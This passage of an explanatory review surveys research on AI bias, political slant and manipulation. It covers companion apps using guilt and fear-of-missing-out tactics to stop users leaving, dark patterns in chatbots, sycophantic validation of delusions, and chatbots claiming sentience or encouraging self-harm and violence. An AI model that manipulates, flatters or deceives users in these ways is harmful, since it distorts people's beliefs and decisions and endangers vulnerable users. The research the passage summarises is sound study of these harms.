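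Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objected that the models may have responded to a polished style rather than the author's identity, and that some of the human texts may have been worse. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) replied that sellers often hire professionals to describe products and that scientists work hard on their abstracts. They accepted that style might be the cause, but argued that it is still a mistake for a model to treat the style of a description as evidence about the product, and that this puts people who write without a model at a disadvantage. Their argument seems right for products but less certain for abstracts, because clear writing may be a fair reason to choose a paper for a literature review.

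The human comparison is the weakest part of the study. It involved 13 research assistants, six for each type of item, and people may have biases of their own. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of answers to questions in global health, human raters favoured human answers more strongly than GPT-5 or Gemini favoured answers from their own model families. If Laurito's assistants also favoured human writing, that bias would account for part of the difference between their choices and the models'. But they chose GPT-4's text more often than not for papers and films, so a general dislike of machine-written prose cannot explain their choices.

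In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the original data to test whether models also favour their own writing in particular. After adjusting for how attractive each model's writing was to all the others, he found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The analysis would almost certainly have detected an advantage of 5 points, but could have missed one of 2 or 3. Any such favouritism is therefore much smaller than the gap between models and people on GPT-4's product descriptions, which was at least 41 points for every model. If newer models share this preference for model-written text, a seller could use any one of them to write descriptions that the others favour, and a seller who used none would be at a disadvantage with all of them.

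### Political slant

Political slant is harder to audit with matched pairs, because two opposing requests always differ in more than their politics. For example, the evidence for one policy may be stronger than the evidence against it. Auditors must decide what counts as an unbiased answer, and developers and independent researchers have chosen different standards.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests, such as for one essay supporting a Democratic health policy and another supporting a Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the answers in each pair showed similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

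Using one of the tested models as the grader could have favoured Claude, but GPT-5 agreed with its judgements on 92% of a sample, and two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude. A more serious problem is that the Claude models were tested with their system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini were tested without one. Anthropic acknowledged that system prompts can noticeably change the result, so GPT-5's lower score may not reflect how ChatGPT behaves.

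OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions that staff wrote on 100 topics, with five per topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for faults such as stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side and amplifying the user's anger. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored about 30% better than the company's earlier models. Neutral questions produced little bias, while emotionally charged ones produced more, and charged liberal questions produced the most. Some of this bias resembles sycophancy, since the model adopts the slant of the person asking.

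OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers, or 100,000 per billion, show any political bias. Most answers have nothing to do with politics, so the figure does not measure how often the model is biased when asked about politics. If 1% of answers were political, for example, up to 1% of those could be biased.

Independent research based on public opinion was less favorable than the developers' figures. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two colleagues found that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in popular models' answers on contentious topics, as Harrison (2025) reported for Stanford's business school. Because the parties agreed, the result is unlikely to reflect only conservative suspicion. However, the study measured perception, and readers may see an accurate answer as slanted. It also came out before GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet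 4.5, so newer models may explain some of the difference from the developers' figures.

The measures would give different results even for the same model. A chatbot that writes equally good essays for both sides on request can still lean left when a user asks an open question. It would score well on Anthropic's test, but Hall's readers would complain about its slant. Both developers' tests also focus on US politics and use models as graders, and a grader trained on much the same text as the model it grades may treat the same wording as neutral. Developers can also train their models towards their own tests. Anthropic rewards Claude in training for traits close to those its test measures, which may make Claude fairer in general or only better at the kind of request in the test.

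Models can also introduce bias when a user has not asked for their view. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examined how models change the opinions in people's posts when improving them. Google's Gemma 3 12B shifted the opinions on every topic tested, making the posts more favourable to the subject in all cases except atheism. The models' stated opinions of atheism were positive, but their edits tended to make users' posts about it more negative, so an audit that only asked for their opinions would have got the direction of that bias wrong.

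## Manipulation measured in products and conversation logs

Manipulation often develops over a whole conversation, so a pair of matched prompts rarely reveals it. Some researchers hold scripted conversations with released products and count the manipulative replies. Others analyse logs of real conversations, where they can see how chatbots treat users but can't control what those users say.

### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

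In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found farewells in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations in logs from three chatbots. Longer conversations were more likely to include one. When a user says goodbye instead of just closing the app, the chatbot's reply could change their mind.

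The researchers then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, after which they sent a goodbye from a preset list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all. Two of the researchers read every reply and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics:

- premature exit, which makes users feel they are leaving too soon
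- fear of missing out, which hints at a reward for staying
- emotional neglect, which implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot
- pressure to respond, which demands answers to questions
- ignoring the goodbye
- restraint, which suggests that the user can't leave without permission

PolyBuzz used at least one of these tactics in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never used any. The study's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish; with Flourish included, the rate across all 1,200 replies is 31%.

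The paper's abstract describes these as "real farewells", but only the apps' replies were real. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked characters at random from the popular ones on screen. A character written as a jealous lover might well beg the user to stay, and someone who chose that character might expect it. The audit therefore measures what these apps produce but cannot separate the company's design from the fiction users select. De Freitas and colleagues left open whether the replies came from training or developers' instructions, or were an unplanned side effect. Flourish shows that an app can avoid such replies, but a single exception can't show which design choice made the difference.

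### Do the tactics work, and what do they cost?

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these replies keep people talking by having 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or a scripted reply using one of five tactics. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. The researchers paid participants for the extra time but didn't tell them beforehand, so they had no financial reason to stay.

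In a later experiment, 1,137 people read a single exchange with a fictional app and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines these results with those of the audit. Its percentages add up to more than 100 because some replies used several tactics.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent after the reply | Intention to stop using the app |
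|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Restraint | 13% | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Pressure to respond | 20% | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Premature exit | 34% | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Emotional neglect | 21% | 0.93 | 70.0 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested |

All five tactics prolonged the conversation. The most effective was fear of missing out, in which the chatbot said it wanted to tell the user one more thing before they left. People stayed for an average of 98 seconds after this reply, compared with 16 seconds after a neutral farewell. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is correct for the number of messages, but the baseline was almost zero.

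Participants' answers to a questionnaire linked the extra messages to curiosity after the hint about one more thing, and to anger after all five tactics, which suggests that they did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. Guilt had no measurable effect, perhaps because 15 minutes is too short to grow very attached to a chatbot. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. About 75% of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it, so many of the extra messages were attempts to end the conversation.

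The researchers had scripted the chatbot's hint that it had one more thing to say, so it presumably had nothing in particular to tell. The hint therefore exploited people's curiosity under false pretences, even though asking "what is it?" may be a sensible response. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint prolonged conversations about equally whether participants had been chatting for five minutes or fifteen.

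The risk to the company depended on the tactic. Restraint and emotional neglect made people much more likely to say they would quit the app, warn others about it or think the company deserved to be sued. Fear of missing out had no significant effect on any of these measures, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. A company that tracked only usage and complaints would therefore have good reason to keep using fear of missing out, the most effective tactic. However, people gave these ratings after a single message from an imaginary app, and they might lose patience with a real companion that tried to keep them talking every time they said goodbye.

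### Manipulative design in general chatbots

Companion apps sell a relationship, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how general chatbots behave. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 14 general language models for dark patterns, a web design term for features that steer users against their own intentions. They wrote example prompts meant to provoke six kinds of behaviour and used language models to generate more, for a total of 660. Three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) then judged all 9,240 answers, and human specialists reviewed samples of those judgements.

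| Category | What the judges looked for | Average rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing a text's meaning when asked to summarise or rephrase it | 79% | GPT-4o, 52% | Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, 94% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is | 77% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% | Llama 3 70B, 97% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful material, such as misinformation | 55% | Claude 3 Opus, 15% | Mistral 7B, 86% |
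| Anthropomorphisation | Implying that the chatbot is a person | 35% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1% | Mixtral 8x7B, 76% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% | Mistral 7B, 1% | GPT-4, 64% |
| Sycophancy | Reinforcing the user's views with even slight dishonesty | 13% | Claude 3 Opus, 1% | Mistral 7B, 32% |

These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use because the prompts were designed to provoke the behaviour. The overall average of 48% is also hard to interpret. Someone who asks for misinformation and gets it has not been manipulated, and a model may distort a summary because it summarises badly. The comparisons between models are more informative, since every model received the same prompts.

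Kran and colleagues conclude that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. Their test can't establish this, because a model could pick up the same preference from its training text without anyone intending it. The judges may also have had preferences, since the Gemini judge was more lenient than the others about brand bias in Gemini models. All 14 models date from before 2025, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest.

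### A million and a half conversations with Claude

Anthropic has looked for harmful influence in its users' conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They had language models classify and summarise the conversations to protect users' privacy.

They were looking for what they call situational disempowerment. A conversation disempowers people to the extent that it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers measured disempowerment *potential*, the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. They graded each of the three kinds from none to severe:

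- Reality distortion is mild if the model leaves a mistaken statistic uncorrected, and severe if it confirms a delusion or invents information.
- Value judgement distortion is mild if the user occasionally asks for the model's opinion on a moral question, and severe if the user systematically leaves such questions to the model.
- Action distortion is mild if the user asks whether to send a message now, and severe if the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

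This concept is broader than manipulation. If someone asks Claude to write a message to a former partner and sends it unchanged, the conversation may carry a risk of action distortion even though Claude did not bypass the user's judgement. Reality distortion is closer to manipulation. Its most common form was sycophantic validation, in which Claude emphatically confirmed what the user already suspected, such as a plot by colleagues or a divine calling. Users usually asked for this confirmation and then built on it, and most such conversations escalated.

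Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those on either healthcare and wellness or society and culture. It appeared in less than 1% of conversations on software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

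The classifier detected signs in 0.048% of conversations that users had already acted on a distorted belief, for example by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users had done something that seemed contrary to their own values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretting it. Both figures are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly.

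Sharma and colleagues illustrate the scale with a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. At a rate of 0.076%, about 76,000 of those conversations would carry a severe risk of reality distortion. That would put 76,000 people at risk if each had one such conversation that day, or 7,600 if each had ten. The calculation assumes that the chatbot and its users behave like Claude and its users, which may be far from true.

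Small classification errors matter a great deal when the behaviour is this rare. Anthropic reports that over 95% of the classifier's grades fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a moderate case graded severe still counts as a success. If the classifier wrongly graded one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce about 50,000 false alarms a day on the imaginary chatbot, or two-thirds of the 76,000. The first screening step caused the opposite error by discarding about a tenth of the conversations that deserved a moderate or severe grade. The researchers caution against treating their rates as precise.

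### A rise over time, and higher ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited period, so Sharma and colleagues instead studied the trend in more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

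The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took place over several months, and the new models alone should have caused a more sudden change. A shift towards personal subjects can't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Claude may also have made fewer simple mistakes, so that fewer people left ratings to complain about them and personal conversations became a larger share of those rated. In that case, the trend in the ratings could have occurred without any change in ordinary use.

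Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion. They also rated conversations above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. Ratings fell below average when users had acted against their own values, probably because many of them had noticed and regretted it. Developers therefore can't use thumbs-up ratings to detect distortions that users haven't recognised, which is a further reason to distrust the kind of reward signal that OpenAI added to GPT-4o in April 2025.

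Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply, which weakens the comparison. Anthropic also tested one of its preference models, which score answers during training. For each of 360 invented prompts, it used the model to score up to 32 answers and selected the one with the highest score. This did not much change how common disempowering answers were. On those prompts, at least, the preference model did not favour such answers, as users' ratings might suggest it would, but it also did little to prevent them.

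### Logs from people who reported delusions

Anthropic's figures cover a broad sample of conversations but give little detail about any one person. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 people in depth. All had reported, or had relatives who reported, psychological harm from a chatbot, and many came from a support group. Their logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, or about 250 conversations per person. Four-fifths of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

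The researchers listed 28 behaviours and had a Gemini model look for them in every message. They found delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. About half of the users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as one about travelling faster than light.

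Moore and colleagues give two figures for sycophancy, over 70% and over 80% of the chatbots' messages. Both are far above the 13% in DarkBench, but the studies defined sycophancy differently. DarkBench required some dishonesty, while Moore and colleagues also counted messages that merely summarised what the user had said, so a patient human listener would score highly too.

The chatbots' responses to users in crisis are more alarming. Two researchers checked every message that the Gemini model had labelled as showing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal labels, but only 82 of the 133 violent ones. After the suicidal messages, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated it 9.9% of the time. After the violent messages, they discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper says in two places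 that the chatbots encouraged violence in a third of cases, but elsewhere gives 17%. The lower figure may be an error, since it nearly matches the rate for discouraging violence.

The rest of the coding is less reliable, because nobody could check nearly 400,000 messages by hand. In a sample of 560, Gemini agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.57 against the human majority, while the humans scored 0.61 among themselves. Much of the disagreement therefore reflects how hard it is to judge whether a message is, for example, delusional or part of a role-play.

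These logs can't show how common delusional conversations are. Like the conversations quoted in lawsuits, they became available because something had gone wrong, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. OpenAI has estimated how common problems such as suicidal intentions are among its users, but only a company with access to everyone's conversations can make such estimates. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records with independent researchers, including borderline cases where no one reported harm. These would help researchers learn which early signs distinguish a harmful conversation from one that is merely strange.

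The logs also don't show what state the users were in before they began. Someone who is already becoming delusional may talk to a chatbot for longer and steer it towards strange subjects. Moore and colleagues found that conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have talked longer and invited more affection.

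It is equally hard to know what would have happened without the chatbot. People developed delusions about technology long before chatbots existed. Psychiatric literature from 1919 describes patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. Some of the 19 might have become ill anyway, perhaps later or less severely. Only experiments that assign people to different chatbots, such as the study of sycophancy that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026, can directly test how a chatbot changes its users.

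### Replaying the conversations with newer models

Researchers can at least find out how a different model would have replied. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses 589 excerpts, each up to 20 messages long, from the conversations of 18 users in the same collection of logs. For each user message, the researchers gave a newer model the original conversation up to that point and had it write the next reply. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviours linked to delusions. The method resembles OpenAI's deployment simulation, but it uses conversations known to have gone badly.

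In the excerpts, the original chatbots had produced delusional content, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient, in 86% of their replies. When the researchers ran newer tests on the same excerpts, the rate was 16% for GPT-5.4 and 50% for GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies. The researchers had chosen the excerpts because the original replies were harmful, so a second attempt by the same model would probably have a lower rate. The original product may also have used memory or a system prompt that the test left out. It is therefore fairer to compare GPT-5.4 with the 50% than with the 86%, and the improvement is still large.

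Other developers' models did worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced delusional content in 64% of its replies, and a version of Grok 4.20 did so in 70%. Newer or larger models were not always better. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, had a rate of 32%. Anthropic's large Claude Opus 4.7 expressed affection or a personal bond with the user about twice as often as its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

The test is partly artificial because the researchers never fed the new replies back into the conversation. Each of the user's later messages still responds to the original chatbot. If GPT-5.4 had questioned a user's theory at the start, the user might have dropped it, argued or switched to a more agreeable chatbot.

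Longer conversations made several of the behaviours more common. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to excerpts in which users expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm 41% of the time, up from 30%. This fits OpenAI's admission in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The main results, based on no more than 20 messages, therefore probably understate the risk to users whose conversations run to hundreds.

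## Experiments on people who use biased or flattering systems

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people to systems at random, so any later difference between large groups probably comes from the system. The farewell experiments used this method to study a single manipulative message. Other researchers have used it to study flattery, weeks of regular use and slanted advice.

### Flattery in a single conversation

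In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 models side with the user. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as lying or forging a signature. A language model labelled the answers. The endorsement rate was *A* / (*A* + *N*), where *A* is the number of answers that explicitly affirmed the user's action and *N* is the number that explicitly did not.

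On the advice requests, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher on average. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the forum disputes, although the forum's users had judged every writer to be in the wrong. They endorsed the harmful acts 47% of the time on average.

The paper's headline finding is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This matches the average of the three figures, which seem to be differences in percentage points. If so, the models' rate on the advice requests would be about 87%, while treating 48% as a relative increase would give 58%. The rate also excludes answers that took no explicit side. The median model took a side on only 885 of the 3,027 advice requests, so a rate of 87% would mean that it endorsed the user in about a quarter of all its answers to those requests.

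Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 US participants. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a flattering or a critical chatbot over eight turns. Everyone rated how right they had been, how willing they were to repair the relationship (by apologising, for example) and what they thought of the adviser. The table gives the estimated effect of flattery compared with criticism on seven-point scales.

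| Experiment | Participants | Conviction of being right | Willingness to repair | Quality of the answer | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, source varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Among those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

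The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts. Willingness to repair fell by about 10%, which implies a drop from roughly 4.9 to 4.4, so the average participant was still more willing than unwilling. People know much more about their own disputes than about one they have just read, so a few messages may sway them less. An advantage of the imagined disputes is that outsiders had judged the person to be in the wrong. In some of the real conflicts, which nobody had judged, the flattering chatbot may have been correct.

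None of the experiments included a neutral adviser. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. The gap between the groups could therefore come from flattery making people more stubborn, criticism making them more humble, or both.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, add the missing comparison with a neutral chatbot, which they created by using a second model call to remove validating language from GPT-4o's replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with a flattering chatbot about a conflict did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. This suggests that criticism may account for a good part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found. However, the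 two studies measured different outcomes, and someone can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more.

Flattery did affect how people viewed their next conversation. In another of Ibrahim's experiments, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two chatbots and then imagined raising it with someone close to them. Those who had talked with the flattering chatbot expected to need more effort to be understood (*d* = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through (*d* = 0.26). *d* is the difference between the group averages in standard deviations. At *d* = 0.2, a random member of the group with the higher average outscores a random member of the other about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

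### Weeks of use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large trial of prolonged use, by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Researchers asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

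The differences between the groups were small. After adjustment for time spent chatting, people with the engaging voice scored 0.11 lower than text users on a five-point scale of dependence and 0.03 lower on a four-point scale of loneliness. Personal topics raised loneliness by 0.03 compared with a free choice of topic but lowered dependence by 0.06. The adjustment probably makes the voice versions look better than they were, because it removes any harm that came from people chatting longer when they used voice. People with the engaging voice chatted for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text users, and longer use was associated with worse scores.

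In the trial, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers allowed for their scores at the start. This is the trial's most widely relevant finding but also its least certain, because participants chose how long to chat, and those whose month was going badly may have turned to the chatbot more. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across all groups, but there was no comparison group without ChatGPT, so the time of year could explain the changes.

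Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and most did little more than the study required. They received $100 for completing the study, according to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The trial is therefore weak evidence about people who choose to talk with a chatbot for hours. It also did not vary how much the model flattered users.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the model's behaviour directly. They found a direction *v* in the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, through humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. Adding a multiple of it changes the activity *h* to

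*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*

where a positive λ makes the model warmer and a negative one makes it more distant. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked every weekday with one of five versions, from λ = −1 to λ = 1.

The warm versions increased people's sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points out of 100 compared with the distant versions, and their intention to seek AI companionship by about 6. Attachment peaked at a warmth of λ = 0.5 and was lower at the warmest setting. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 is at about 0.28, so developers who make their models somewhat warmer could increase attachment.

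The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being (0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). This is strong evidence against a large average benefit or harm within a month. The warm versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the four weeks.

Kirk and colleagues also classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because their attachment rose while their liking for the model fell. But the researchers sorted people into four groups by whether each of these two trends went up or down, and random, unrelated trends would put about 25% in each group. The comparison between versions is more informative, and implies one additional person with this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a distant one.

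Ibrahim and colleagues ran the longest randomised test of flattery itself. They assigned 1,364 US adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot, and those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. The gap between people's inclination to seek advice from the chatbot and from friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the flattering version than with the neutral one (*d* = 0.19). Flattery did not significantly change the other three primary outcomes, which were how understood participants felt by other people, their intellectual humility and how favourably they rated themselves against the average person.

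They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, but spent no less time with others. The researchers had preregistered satisfaction only as an exploratory measure, so this result needs replication. They had also chosen topics on which flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, which may have made the effects larger than in ordinary use. But their chatbot kept no record of earlier conversations, and one with access to a user's history might have had more influence.

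*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a smaller trial, compared three weeks of chatting with the companion app Replika with three weeks of word games. According to a summary of the results in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the two groups, 183 people in total, showed no overall difference in loneliness, social health or relationships, and a month later the word games were more habit-forming. With about 90 people in each group, however, the trial had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was roughly *d* = 0.4 or larger, so it could easily have missed effects as small as those Ibrahim and colleagues found.

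Earlier research was more favourable to companions. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reported that on four days of a seven-day experiment, people who had talked with a chatbot felt less lonely than a control group. This is compatible with the later null results, because a conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening without changing it over a month.

Evidence on longer periods comes from surveys. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and linked sustained companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 original participants answered the second survey, though the researchers adjusted statistically for dropouts. Participants also chose for themselves whether to use the app, so unhappiness may have led to heavier use.

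### Slanted advice

Employers often respond to concerns about biased hiring software by saying that a person makes the final decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this safeguard at the University of Washington in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They had 528 people choose candidates for 16 jobs, including nurse practitioner and housekeeper, with recommendations from a simulated language model. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, and the researchers controlled how strongly the recommendations favoured one race. Participants made 1,526 screening decisions, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*.

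Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or received neutral recommendations, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them about 90% of the time, HR Dive reported. The bias in their choices therefore came from the software. In *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (2025), Wilson and Caliskan argue that such systems can harm the autonomy of the people making hiring decisions and discriminate against applicants.

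No applicant gained or lost a job in this experiment, and participants had little reason to distrust the recommendations. Recruiters who are accountable for their choices might check more carefully. But the severe bias in the experiment was much larger than the gaps audits have found in real models, which reach at most about 12 percentage points. A recruiter would struggle to notice a gap that small from a few decisions, so human review may catch even less of the bias in real models.

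Slanted writing suggestions can also change opinions. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. A writing assistant that favoured one side shifted their posts and their answers to a later survey.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) extended this research to other topics in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' opinions moved towards the position the assistant's suggestions favoured, by roughly half a point on a five-point scale according to Particle.news'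 *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. *Science Advances* published the experiments in March 2026.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that biased suggestions changed opinions more than a ready-made list of arguments did. One explanation is that people come to believe what they have written themselves. That cannot fully explain the effect if, as Particle.news reports, opinions also shifted among people who did not accept the suggested text. Reading a suggestion while deciding what to write may be enough to change someone's opinion.

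A system's slant can affect people who only read its output. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw mock pages of search results, some with an AI summary that took a side on a public issue. Readers' attitudes, intentions and support for policies moved towards the summary's position. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle, but placement made no difference to intentions or policy support.

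Most of these experiments measured opinions soon after a single session, so they cannot show how long a shift lasts. But people do sometimes act on a chatbot's advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a model's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

### Warnings and awareness

Warnings have done little to reduce these effects. In the autocomplete experiments, most participants did not notice the slant, and telling them about it before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift in opinion. People who are warned that an assistant is biased still can't tell from the warning what they would have thought without the assistant, so they may not know how far to correct their views.

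Cheng and colleagues tested a simpler kind of disclosure by telling some participants that a reply came from an AI system and others that the same reply came from a person. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from AI, but flattery had just as much effect on their conviction that they were right and their willingness to repair the conflict. A machine-like tone made no significant difference to these outcomes. This is evidence against relying on AI labels, though the researchers did not warn anyone that the reply might be flattering them.

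In the hiring study, bias fell by 13% among participants who began with an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to look for unconscious associations between groups and traits. According to HR Dive, Wilson thought employers could also reduce bias by using better models.

### Rare harms and vulnerable users

Trials with ordinary volunteers are poor at detecting rare harms. If a flattering chatbot caused a crisis in one user in 1,000 who would otherwise have been well, a trial that gave it to 1,000 people would produce one such case on average, with a 37% chance of producing none. Even if a case occurred, it would barely change the group's average. The null results on emotional health are therefore compatible with serious harm to a small number of people.

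Researchers also have ethical reasons to keep the risk low. Cheng and colleagues asked participants for relatively minor conflicts, and Kirk and colleagues monitored them throughout. Nobody could ethically assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot that encourages despair. Business Standard noted in an article on Bowen Wan's death that the experiments by Cheng and colleagues do not prove that sycophancy caused his death.

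The available data do not suggest that only vulnerable users are affected. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that flattery more strongly affected people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. But their sample may have included too few isolated or delusional people to show how such users would respond.

Most outcomes were also self-reported, and people who say they would apologise may not do so. Kirk and colleagues added a behavioural measure by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot at the end of the study. About 44% did. The rates for the warm and distant versions did not differ significantly on average, although participants had reported greater attachment to the warm ones in questionnaires.

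### Why approval is a poor test of quality

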